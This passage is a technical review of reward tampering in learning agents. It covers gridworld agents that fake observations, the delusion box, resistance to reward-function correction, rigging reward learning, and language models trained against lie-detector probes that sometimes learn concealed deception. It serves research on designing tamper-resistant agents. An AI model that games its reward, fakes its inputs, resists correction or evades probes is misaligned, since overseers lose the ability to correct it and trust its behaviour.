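Both claims assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the agent's code. Suppose a second agent will cooperate only with partners whose reward function favours cooperation. The first agent may then install such a function to gain the second agent's cooperation, and the result may well score highly under its current function.

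Claim 2 also assumes that the reward function is *uninformative*, meaning that it provides no information about what happens next beyond what the current state and action provide. If a user's reaction to a changed reward function could reveal something useful about the world, a TI-considering agent may change the function to provoke that reaction. Claim 3 does not need this assumption. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see a later reward function, so it cannot plan to learn from one.

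Finally, both claims require a *state-based* reward function, one that scores the state at a given time regardless of which reward function is in place at that time. A designer could easily violate this by including a penalty for any change to the reward function, intended to deter tampering. A correction by the user would trigger the penalty, so even a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to avoid the user and would lose the indifference that Claim 3 guarantees.

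Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the three assumptions will hold only partly in many settings. They recommend judging case by case how far each one fails and what the consequences are.

### Results in the first gridworld

In the first world of rocks and diamonds, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. The three designs lead to different optimal behaviour:

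| Agent | What it does to the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone | Diamonds |

The TI-considering agent changes no parameters, yet it tampers by the paper's definition, because the designer was relying on it to pass the user. Claim 2 therefore limits the agent to one kind of interference but does not guarantee against tampering. That interference is harmless unless the initial function is wrong. The 2016 paper similarly warns that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a wrong initial utility function, and that an agent whose function is supposed to improve through learning may modify itself to stop learning.

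Only the TI-ignoring agent does the intended task, and it does so partly because of the board's layout. An agent with no incentive to influence its reward function also has no incentive to seek a correction to it, so this agent would keep collecting rocks if the user stood in a far corner.

### From states to observations

Claims 2 and 3 concern agents that compute R(Sₜ; Θₖ), as if the reward function had direct access to the state. In practice the function receives an observation

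Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ),

where Θᴼₜ describes how the observation depends on the task-relevant features of the world at time t. If the reward function uses only the latest observation, a current-reward-function agent maximizes

R(Oₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Oₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Oₘ; Θₖ).

The 2021 paper contains pseudo-code for a more general TI-ignoring agent of this type, whose reward can depend on the whole history. The agent holds the reward function constant and applies it to the observations it expects to receive.

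Holding the reward function constant removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. It leaves the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ intact, so the agent's action can still change Θᴼ₂, which affects the observation and therefore the reward. In Claim 6, Everitt and colleagues state that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function. The claim covers only standard agents, but their diagrams imply that it also applies to current-reward-function agents.

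The second gridworld, which has fake diamonds, shows that this incentive can actually occur. The reward function there never changes, so Θₜ equals Θₖ at every step, and a current-reward-function agent maximizes the same sum as a standard agent. There is also no time-inconsistency, so the TI-considering and TI-ignoring designs coincide. Faking the diamonds is optimal for the standard agent, so it is optimal for both of these designs too.

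A comparison of the two worlds shows why the protection works in one and fails in the other. For simplicity, suppose that the reward function in the first world is correct from the start, and that the agent can bring one diamond and one rock to an empty goal area. In the second world there is one real diamond to deliver. The rewards per step are then:

| Plan | By the later function | By the present function | Intended reward |
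|---|---|---|---|
| First world: deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First world: set both parameters to +1, deliver diamond and rock | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second world: deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second world: show four fake diamonds | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the first world, a standard agent prefers the tampering plan, which will yield a reward of 2. A current-reward-function agent delivers the diamond instead, because its present function gives the tampering plan 0. In the second world, the present function itself scores the fakes higher, because it counts diamonds in an image and the image with fakes shows four rather than one. Evaluating plans with the present function therefore does not prevent tampering in this world.

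Faking takes longer to set up, so it earns less reward than the honest plan in short episodes but more in long ones. Suppose that delivering the real diamond takes 3 steps and setting up the fakes takes 10. Over m steps, the honest plan earns m − 3 and faking earns 4(m − 10), so faking earns more in any episode of 13 steps or more. Over 100 steps, it earns 360 instead of 97.

Capping the reward at 1 per step would make delivering the diamond the better plan here, but only because it is quicker. If delivery took 15 steps, the agent would again do better with fakes. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies a related case, in which agents have a capped reward and a tamper action that produces reward without helping with the task.

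### The reward signal as an input

The 2016 paper mentions the same gap in a footnote. Its theorem shows that the chess agent will not replace its utility function, but it does not rule out tampering with the chessboard program. The agent could still make that program report high rewards for games it is not winning. The example's utility function returns the last reward received, so the agent can leave the function unchanged and still falsify the number it returns.

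Whether the guarantee covers the reward signal therefore depends on how the agent evaluates its plans. If it runs the reward program on predicted states, it gains nothing by hijacking the wire that carries the program's output, because the evaluation doesn't use the number on the wire. If its reward function amounts to "return the number on the wire", the signal is an input, and the agent can falsify it like any other input. *Embedded Agency* similarly requires that the agent in Dewey's design not treat its utility function as a black box, though it may learn an approximation of the function over time.

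This also explains why writers disagree about whether such designs solve "wireheading", a common name for an agent seizing control of its own reward. The 2021 tampering paper uses the word for tampering with the reward program or its output, which current-reward-function optimization addresses. The 2016 paper uses it only for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, which is outside the scope of its theorem. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) includes any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, which covers both. Demski and Garrabrant are right that the problem vanishes for an agent that would otherwise take over the source of its reward. A LessWrong post, *a utility maximizing varient of aixi*, is also right, about inputs, when it objects that a utility function over observations "still only takes what the agent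 can see", so the agent would hack its input channel.

### Fixing the observation function as well

If holding the reward function constant protects the reward function, the designer might try the same with the camera. The agent would then maximize the sum of

R(O(Sₜ; Θᴼₖ); Θₖ),

which scores each future state by what the camera *in its present condition* would show. Taping pictures to the lens would gain the agent nothing, because the evaluation would use the lens as it was before.

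A reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so the agent can run it on any string at any time. The observation function is harder to run because it takes a state of the world. To run it on a predicted state, the agent would need a detailed and accurate simulation of the world and the camera in it. Even a perfect simulation of the camera's hardware would not be enough, because a photograph held in front of the lens would fool the simulated camera too. The designer would have to specify how the image relates to the real diamonds, and a designer who could do that might as well write a reward function for the diamonds themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead bases the reward on the agent's model of the world.

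### Shared and separate observations

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function loses information when it fakes the image, and it may need that information to earn later rewards (the path Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁). Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* presents the purest form of this trade-off in the delusion box, a thought experiment in which an agent can modify its own inputs in any way it likes.

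In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent loses little by obscuring its view, because it needs the view only to find the goal area and can remember the way. It can also clear the lens at any time.

Suppose instead that the agent has to find a charging station from time to time, and that with a covered lens it can last only 20 steps in the goal area before its battery runs out. If it fakes the diamonds at the start, it now earns 4 × 20 = 80 over the episode, less than the 97 it would earn honestly. But if it delivers the real diamond and stays honest until step 70, it earns 67. It can then spend 10 steps setting up the fakes, earning nothing, and collect 80 in the last 20 steps, for a total of 147. The need for information postpones the tampering but doesn't prevent it, because information loses its value as the episode nears its end.

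With separate cameras, the agent has no reason to wait before covering the reward function's camera. It can do so at the start, still see the charging station, and earn close to 360, minus the time it spends charging. The same is true when the reward function reads a log file the agent never consults. Programs that grade code are similarly vulnerable, because the agent writes their input.

The diagram also implies that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to stop a user from reprogramming its reward function, even if the new function would ignore fake diamonds, because its plans don't take later functions into account. But it does have a reason to stop the user from peeling the pictures off the lens, because its current reward function would then no longer detect four diamonds.

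## Rewards based on histories or on the agent's beliefs

An agent can still feed false observations to a fixed reward function. Two other designs therefore change the function's input, either to the agent's entire history of actions and observations or to the agent's estimate of the state of the world.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau devised the delusion box as an extreme case of false input. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box. If the world sends out the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

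o = d(oᵉ).

Initially d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program. The agent then controls every observation that it and its reward function will receive.

An agent whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1 will use the box to set that reward to 1. It does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it. Relying on the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box once

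P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 67% with an honest reward of 0.5 and 91% with one of 0.9. It is below 100% whenever the honest reward is below 1, so an agent that can become arbitrarily sure of the box by exploring will eventually use it.

Ring and Orseau make similar arguments for two other agents. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, and it fakes those observations if that is quicker than actually reaching the goal. The other earns reward by predicting its observations, so it makes them trivially predictable. Both have to overwrite their observations of the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent can overwrite the reward alone and lose no other information. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments,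 not theorems. They also note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine design would not keep an agent from using the box.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that receives all earlier actions and observations can use more information than one that receives only the latest image. According to Claim 7 of the 2021 tampering paper, some history-based reward function avoids the input-tampering problem if some deterministic policy reliably does the task.

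To prove this, let π be the policy. Because π is deterministic, it prescribes exactly one action after each history. Let the reward at time t be 1 if every action so far is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the most reward by following π, which does the task. Faking an observation doesn't help, because the agent has to depart from π to do it and earns nothing from then on. For the gridworld with fake diamonds, Everitt and colleagues describe a function that gives reward only if the agent steps up, steps to the right and then stops, which is the optimal way to deliver the diamond.

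A designer who can write this function already knows π and could run it. People use reinforcement learning when they can recognize a good result but do not know how to achieve it. The function in the proof instead rewards only one way of achieving the result, so it would give no reward for a faster way that the designer had not thought of.

A more useful history-based function would recognize the result itself. For example, it might ignore any diamond that appears in the image just after the agent visits the tile that adds fakes. But this rule covers only the trick the designer anticipated, and an agent that found another way to mark the lens would again earn reward for fakes. Claim 7 guarantees that a suitable function exists but gives no way to find one without already knowing how to do the task.

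The premise of the claim can also fail, because it holds only if the observations give the agent some information about the task. For example, if a diamond lies under one of two identical covers and the agent can lift only one, no deterministic policy reliably finds it.

The claim also doesn't cover an agent that can edit the record of its own actions. In the paper's model, the agent can corrupt observations but not this record. An agent that could falsify the record would list the actions π prescribes while taking different ones. The design also needs current-reward-function optimization, since a reward function can't withhold reward after the agent has replaced it.

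### Rewarding what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent should compute its utility from a learned model of its environment. He starts from an analogy with his own judgements. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident from his mental model of the world that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the real world, because he knows the film is fiction.

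Everitt and colleagues express the idea in terms of belief states. An agent may plan with a predictive model, which forecasts future observations from past ones and a proposed policy. Such a model often summarizes the history in a belief state Bₜ, which may be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function computes R(Bₜ; Θ) instead of R(Oₜ; Θ), so an observation affects the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

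If an agent tapes four pictures of diamonds to its lens, a good predictive model takes the tape into account. The resulting belief state represents four pictures and an empty goal area. Suppose, as before, that delivering the one real diamond takes 3 steps and setting up the fakes takes 10. Over 100 steps, the totals are:

| Plan | Reward computed from the image | Reward computed from the belief | Intended reward |
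|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Show four fakes | 360 | 0 | 0 |

In this gridworld, the belief state has to represent real diamonds, even though training may only require the model to predict images. The agent's view is clear at the start and becomes clear again whenever the agent tries to add a fifth fake. To predict what the image will show after that, the model has to keep track of the real diamond behind the pictures. Everitt and colleagues conclude that suitable belief-based reward functions exist for this world, though they do not train one.

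Hibbard's examples give the agent a reason to avoid the delusion box. In one of them, the agent can directly observe a bit in the environment that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. An agent that watches the bit is right on three of every four steps and has a 50% chance of being right on the other, so its average reward is 0.875 per step. If it runs the box constantly, it has to guess on every step, and its average falls to 0.5.

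Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates the idea by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that an agent in a deterministic world no longer needs observations once it has learned an accurate model. Such an agent would neither lose nor gain anything by using the box.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a more general class of utility functions, those that depend only on the inner state of the world, whatever delusion the agent applies. It concludes that an agent maximizing such a function has no incentive to delude itself. According to the paper, Hibbard considers his own proposal different in spirit. One difference is that Hibbard's utility function first has to locate the relevant objects in a model the agent has learned.

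### Changes to the predictive model

Belief-based rewards create a new target for tampering. Instead of faking its observations, an agent might alter its predictive model until it believes in diamonds that aren't there. The remedy is the same as for the reward function. At time k, the agent evaluates future situations by the beliefs that its present model would form about them, so it gains nothing from the false beliefs that corrupting the model would produce.

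Even an innocent change to the model can make the agent time-inconsistent. One model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turns the first model into the second, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. The agent can again either take this inconsistency into account or ignore it.

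Claims 8 and 9 cover these two cases. Both assume a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, as Claims 2 and 3 assumed a private reward function.

By Claim 8, a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The path is A₁ → Θᴾᴹ₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃. Here Θᴾᴹ₂ is the predictive model at the second step, and the *first* model forms the belief B₃. Preserving the model keeps later actions in line with the agent's present objective. But the agent may therefore resist further training, even training that would make its beliefs more accurate.

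By Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. It plans as if its current model would guide all its later actions and does not treat later models as information about the world.

Neither claim establishes that the agent will do its task. Under Claim 9, the agent has no motive to alter how its beliefs represent the world, so that representation can stay stable enough for a reward function to use. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task.

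The design can also be combined with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimization. At time k, the agent then maximizes the sum of R(Bₜ; Θₖ) over future steps, using its current predictive model to form each Bₜ. Under the assumptions of both designs, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its inputs.

### Where the protection fails

The reward function may decode the belief state incorrectly. Suppose it estimates the number of diamonds from the activity of a neural network, and the pattern for a picture of a diamond closely resembles the pattern for a diamond. Four pictures will then earn a reward of 4 again, even though the agent knows they are pictures. Claim 9 does not rule this out, because the agent has not tampered with its predictive model.

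Hibbard's version has a related problem, because the designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function therefore has to describe the objects that matter and rely on an algorithm to find them in the model later. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The description of John Smith may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing.

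Beliefs may also lack the necessary information. A belief state summarizes the history, so it cannot contain more information than the history does. If no observation ever depends on what is in the goal area, training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent the diamonds there. If the agent can find out what is there, the designer can give reward only when the belief state makes it clear that the task is done, which gives the agent a reason to look.

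Corruption that was present from the start is more serious. If a camera has had a picture of a diamond on its lens since before the agent's first observation, and nothing removes the picture and no other evidence exposes it, the agent's history is the same as if a real diamond were in the goal area. The agent may conclude that there is one and collect reward for an empty goal area, without any motive to tamper. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the two worlds produce identical observations, so only a prior assumption can favour one over the other.

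In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on his proposal, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can be wrong about the diamond on the lens even if it is right about everything else it encounters.

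Privacy fails if somebody reads the predictive model and acts on it. Suppose a user brings the robot a fresh battery whenever its model estimates that the charge is low. The robot could alter its model to underestimate the charge, receive more power and deliver more diamonds. Its current model correctly predicts those extra diamonds, so even a TI-ignoring agent has a reason to tamper with its beliefs.

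### Rewards read from language models

A language model has no labelled belief state, but its internal activations carry information such as whether a statement is true. Researchers extract this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations. A probe can also serve as a reward function.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, to make fewer false claims. When one probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores formed part of the reward. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked claims by web search.

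When it used the best of 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim, the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, 13 from retractions and corrections that resolved errors, and 35 from inserting these responses while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its text more accurate. Training accounted for only part of the reduction, since an untrained model with the same monitoring and insertions achieved roughly 31%.

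The probes extracted information that the model could not readily put into words. When the untrained model generated 256 candidates per claim, choosing by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than asking the model to grade its own candidates. Using probes for the reward cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. But the evaluation used the same Gemini-based method as the training labels, so it could miss errors common to both, although Prasad and colleagues also audited results by hand.

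During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing how its own activations represented the truth. This resembles evaluating the future with the present predictive model. In Hibbard's design, however, a fake earns nothing because the agent itself knows it is fake. Here the reward depends on what the frozen copy represents, so a false statement can earn reward if the copy represents it as true or the probe misclassifies it as true.

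Related experiments show that this can happen. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe on the original model's activations to help label training data. Some of the trained models were honest, while others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. Honesty was more likely with a more accurate detector, less exploration during training and a stronger penalty for departing from a reference model. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) also reports both honesty and concealed deception in models trained against deception probes in a coding environment. In the experiment on false claims, the model learned to correct its errors rather than fool the probe, but Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that further optimization would change this.

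## Learning a reward function the agent cannot influence

Designers often want an agent to learn its reward function from people and keep learning while it acts. Current-reward-function optimization suits this poorly because a TI-considering agent may resist corrections to its reward function, while a TI-ignoring agent accepts them but never plans to seek them out.

Another approach treats the reward function as a fact about the world. If that fact is fixed before the agent starts learning, the agent can discover it but can't change it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out what this requires in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

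### Asking a parent

In the running example, a child must choose between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and asks one parent for advice. The parent always gives a definite answer, and the child adopts the corresponding reward function. The banker function R_B is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor function R_D yields 1.

There are four possible histories: MB (the child asks the mother and hears "banker"), MD, FB and FD. A learning process ρ gives each complete history h a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The child's process assigns probability 1 to R_B after MB or FB, and to R_D after MD or FD.

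An environment μ determines what each parent would answer. In μ_BD, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ that assigns a probability to each environment.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* for a prior ξ if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every complete history

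P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

Under this condition, the environment determines the reward function (or its probabilities), and the agent uses the history only to learn which environment it is in. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about the reward function, but they can't change the function or its probabilities.

Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the agent might have learned after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The learning process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy, at the start and from any later point in the episode. The agent then can't expect to push its learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the way an agent investigates a fixed fact doesn't change what it expects, on average,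 to conclude.

### One process, three priors

The child's learning process can meet both conditions, only the weaker one or neither, depending on the prior:

| What the child believes about the parents | Average function if it asks the mother | Average function if it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
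| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the correct reward function by asking either one. But if the child knows how they disagree, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

No suitable rule η exists when the four combinations are equally likely. Suppose one did. After MB, the environments μ_BB and μ_BD are equally likely and the child is certain of R_B, so η must assign R_B probability 1 in μ_BD. After FD, μ_BD and μ_DD are equally likely and the child is certain of R_D, so η must also assign R_D probability 1 in μ_BD. R_B and R_D can't both have probability 1 in the same environment. The child can't predict which career a parent will recommend, but if the parents disagree, its choice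 of parent still determines which reward function it learns.

Whether a process is uninfluenceable therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about the world as well as on the process itself. If a designer builds the process assuming that all supervisors agree, and the agent later learns which one is lenient, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Unriggable learning can still go wrong

In another example from the paper, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black without swapping the sides. Each function has a probability of ½ with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the optimal agent makes the swap.

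Theorem 4 nevertheless provides a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments, that has the same expected reward function after every complete history. The new set of environments also gives the same predictions of the agent's observations. An agent that maximizes expected reward has the same optimal behaviour under both processes, because that behaviour depends only on these expected rewards and predictions.

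For the child with four equally likely combinations, the new rule assigns these functions:

- (3/2)R_B − ½R_D if both parents would say "banker"
- (3/2)R_D − ½R_B if both would say "doctor"
- ½R_B + ½R_D if they would disagree

After MB, the child is equally likely to be in μ_BB or μ_BD, and the average of their two functions is R_B. The other three histories work out the same way. But the functions are odd. For instance, if both parents favour banking, the rule subtracts reward for success as a doctor.

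The theorem does not fix the chess agent's behaviour either. The new process is uninfluenceable but preserves optimal behaviour, so the agent still makes the swap and loses on purpose. Uninfluenceability ensures that the learned reward function depends on facts about the environment, but not necessarily the ones the designer intended. A process that ignores all evidence and always returns "collect rocks" is also uninfluenceable.

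### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 under either reward function:

| Choice | Reward by R_B | Reward by R_D | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions. But the child judges each choice by the function it will have learned afterwards, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn.

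They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. Such a relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserving averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. A riggable process may therefore cause no such loss with its actual reward functions, but it would after some relabelling.

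### Experiments with the two parents

The paper also sets the example in a four-by-three gridworld. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting position and the mother two squares east. Money worth 10 under the banker function lies immediately to the north, and a stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor function lies immediately to the south. The agent loses 0.1 reward each turn. An agent that has asked neither parent assigns each function a probability of ½.

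The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. A second agent, which Armstrong and colleagues call counterfactual, always uses the function that the mother would name, whether or not it visits her. They trained both by Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up, and took the mother's answer as correct:

| Agent's prior | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
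|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With the first prior, the standard agent already knows that the mother will say "banker". But its process gives the banker function full weight only after she says it, so the agent makes a pointless visit and loses 0.4.

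When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking. While it remains undecided, it counts the money as half of 10, or 5, and loses 0.1 for the move, for a total of 4.9. If it asked, it would be left with the doctor function and a reward of at most 1. Under the correct function, the money is worth nothing, so the agent's true reward is −0.1.

With four equally likely combinations, the agent asks the father because he is closer. His answer differs from the mother's half the time, and the agent then collects something worthless, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

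These experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it. The counterfactual agent is designed to pursue the mother's answer, and the scoring uses the same answer, so it was bound to do well. The results are more useful for showing how a riggable or influenceable process can fail when the agent optimizes it properly.

### Learning the intended reward directly

In their 2021 tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse two ways to make reward learning uninfluenceable. In *direct learning*, the agent maximizes the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θ*), even though it does not know Θ*. It starts with a prior over possible values of Θ* and updates that prior using data Dₜ from the user, such as instructions, demonstrations or corrections. The agent cannot tamper with Θ*, because Θ* describes what the designer intended and is not a program stored in a computer.

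The agent can still affect the data. Claim 4 states that its only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The data are private, so they affect the world only through the agent's actions.
- They carry no information about how the world will change.
- The reward does not depend on the data.

Under these assumptions, every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent can benefit from the data only by learning from them. The last assumption fails if, for example, the agent receives reward when a user enters the right password. Armstrong and colleagues mention such a case, where an algorithm has an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

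In the first world of rocks and diamonds, the TI-ignoring agent received its correction because the user stood on its route. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, even if this means a detour, and then collects diamonds. If the world also contained an untrustworthy source of information, the direct learner would disregard it.

To behave like this, the agent has to account for future learning when it plans. For each plan, it should imagine the data the plan would yield, update its estimate of Θ* with that data, and score the plan using the updated estimate. Everitt and colleagues warn that scoring every plan with the current best estimate of Θ* instead produces a TI-ignoring agent.

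Claim 4 gives a weaker guarantee than Claim 3, under which a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. A direct learner may want more information and pursue it in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

### The reward function that would have been

The other construction uses a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under different conditions. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions that a designer might give an agent:

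- Maximize the reward written in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour.
- Maximize the reward that *would have been* written in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on.

Of the three instructions, the agent can rig only the one about the future, by writing the message itself. With the other two, it can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note gives no information about what someone would have written without the agent.

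This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a fixed default policy π. In each environment μ, the new rule assigns reward functions the probabilities they would have had if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula. In the gridworld experiments, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the process treated the function she names as the correct one.

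Everitt and colleagues call the default policy π^safe and choose it to have as little influence on the user as possible. To evaluate a plan, their agent predicts the states and reward-function updates the plan would produce, infers from them which updates the user would have made under π^safe, and scores the predicted states with the reward function those inferred updates produce. If the three assumptions of Claim 2 hold, then by Claim 5 the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

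In the world of rocks and diamonds, π^safe might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that following π^safe would have led to a reward function that rewards diamonds. It can then collect diamonds without visiting the user.

Both constructions let an agent prepare for changes in its objective. For example, an agent that is unsure whether the user wants rocks or diamonds has a reason to avoid destroying either. But both constructions can require a lot of computation.

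### A protected function with false inputs

Uninfluenceability protects the choice of reward function, but not the information that the agent or the function receives afterwards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reward function takes a complete history of actions and observations and returns a number, and the agent's actions affect those observations.

Suppose an agent in the world of fake diamonds has to learn whether its user wants diamonds or rocks. The user chose diamonds yesterday and put the choice in a sealed envelope, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. It returns a reward function that counts diamonds in the current image, and the agent still earns more by taping pictures of diamonds to its lens than by delivering the real diamond. A function that takes the whole history into account could withhold reward for the fakes, but the definition of uninfluenceability does not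 favour it over the one that counts diamonds in an image.

The counterfactual method has the same weakness if the function it recovers takes images as input. Direct learning may do better, because the intended reward depends on the state of the world, not the image. But Everitt and colleagues note that if the agent cannot see the whole state, the designer has to redefine the intended task in terms of the agent's beliefs. Protection against fakes then has the same limits as it does for other belief-based rewards.

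### Corrupted data in direct learning

The data from which the agent learns its reward function may be false. A direct learner interprets data through a likelihood, which gives the probability of each message under each possible intended reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience within the model, and the designer has to supply it.

Suppose the agent initially considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be the goal. Its likelihood function gives each message a 95% chance of naming the right one, with independent errors. After one message that reads "rocks", the agent is 95% sure that the user wants rocks, and after two it is 99.7% sure. If a fault makes the display show "rocks" whatever the user types, the messages contain no information about the goal and the agent should have stayed at 50%.

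A likelihood that allows for the fault can prevent this overconfidence. Suppose it includes a 10% chance that the display is stuck on "rocks". The agent's confidence in rocks then never rises much above 90%, and after 100 identical messages it falls back to about 51%, because a working display would almost certainly have shown some of the user's errors by then. The agent still has not learned that the user wants diamonds, but it is uncertain rather than confident in the wrong answer. This works only because the designer anticipated this kind of fault.

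Designers commonly derive the likelihood from a model of human choice, such as the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a model does not describe data the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted message need not resemble anything a roughly rational user would send. The models may be wrong even for untampered data. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that real human behaviour is much more complex than the standard models used to infer preferences from it. They analyse how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward function becomes faulty.

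A wrong likelihood can also bring back the incentive to tamper. For example, an agent might learn from experience that unplugging a cable makes the display show "rocks", while its likelihood, which the designer wrote separately, still treats every message on the display as the user's answer. If rocks are easier to collect, the agent has a reason to unplug the cable, because it can predict that the message will lead it to conclude that the user wants rocks. Claim 4 does not cover this agent, since it applies only to agents that predict and interpret data with the same model.

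### Corrupted data under the default policy

The counterfactual method does not need a hand-written likelihood for the user's data. If users update the reward function through a stable process that the agent can learn, the agent can estimate what that process would have produced under π^safe. If the estimate is right, corruption that the agent causes by departing from π^safe does not affect the counterfactual reward function.

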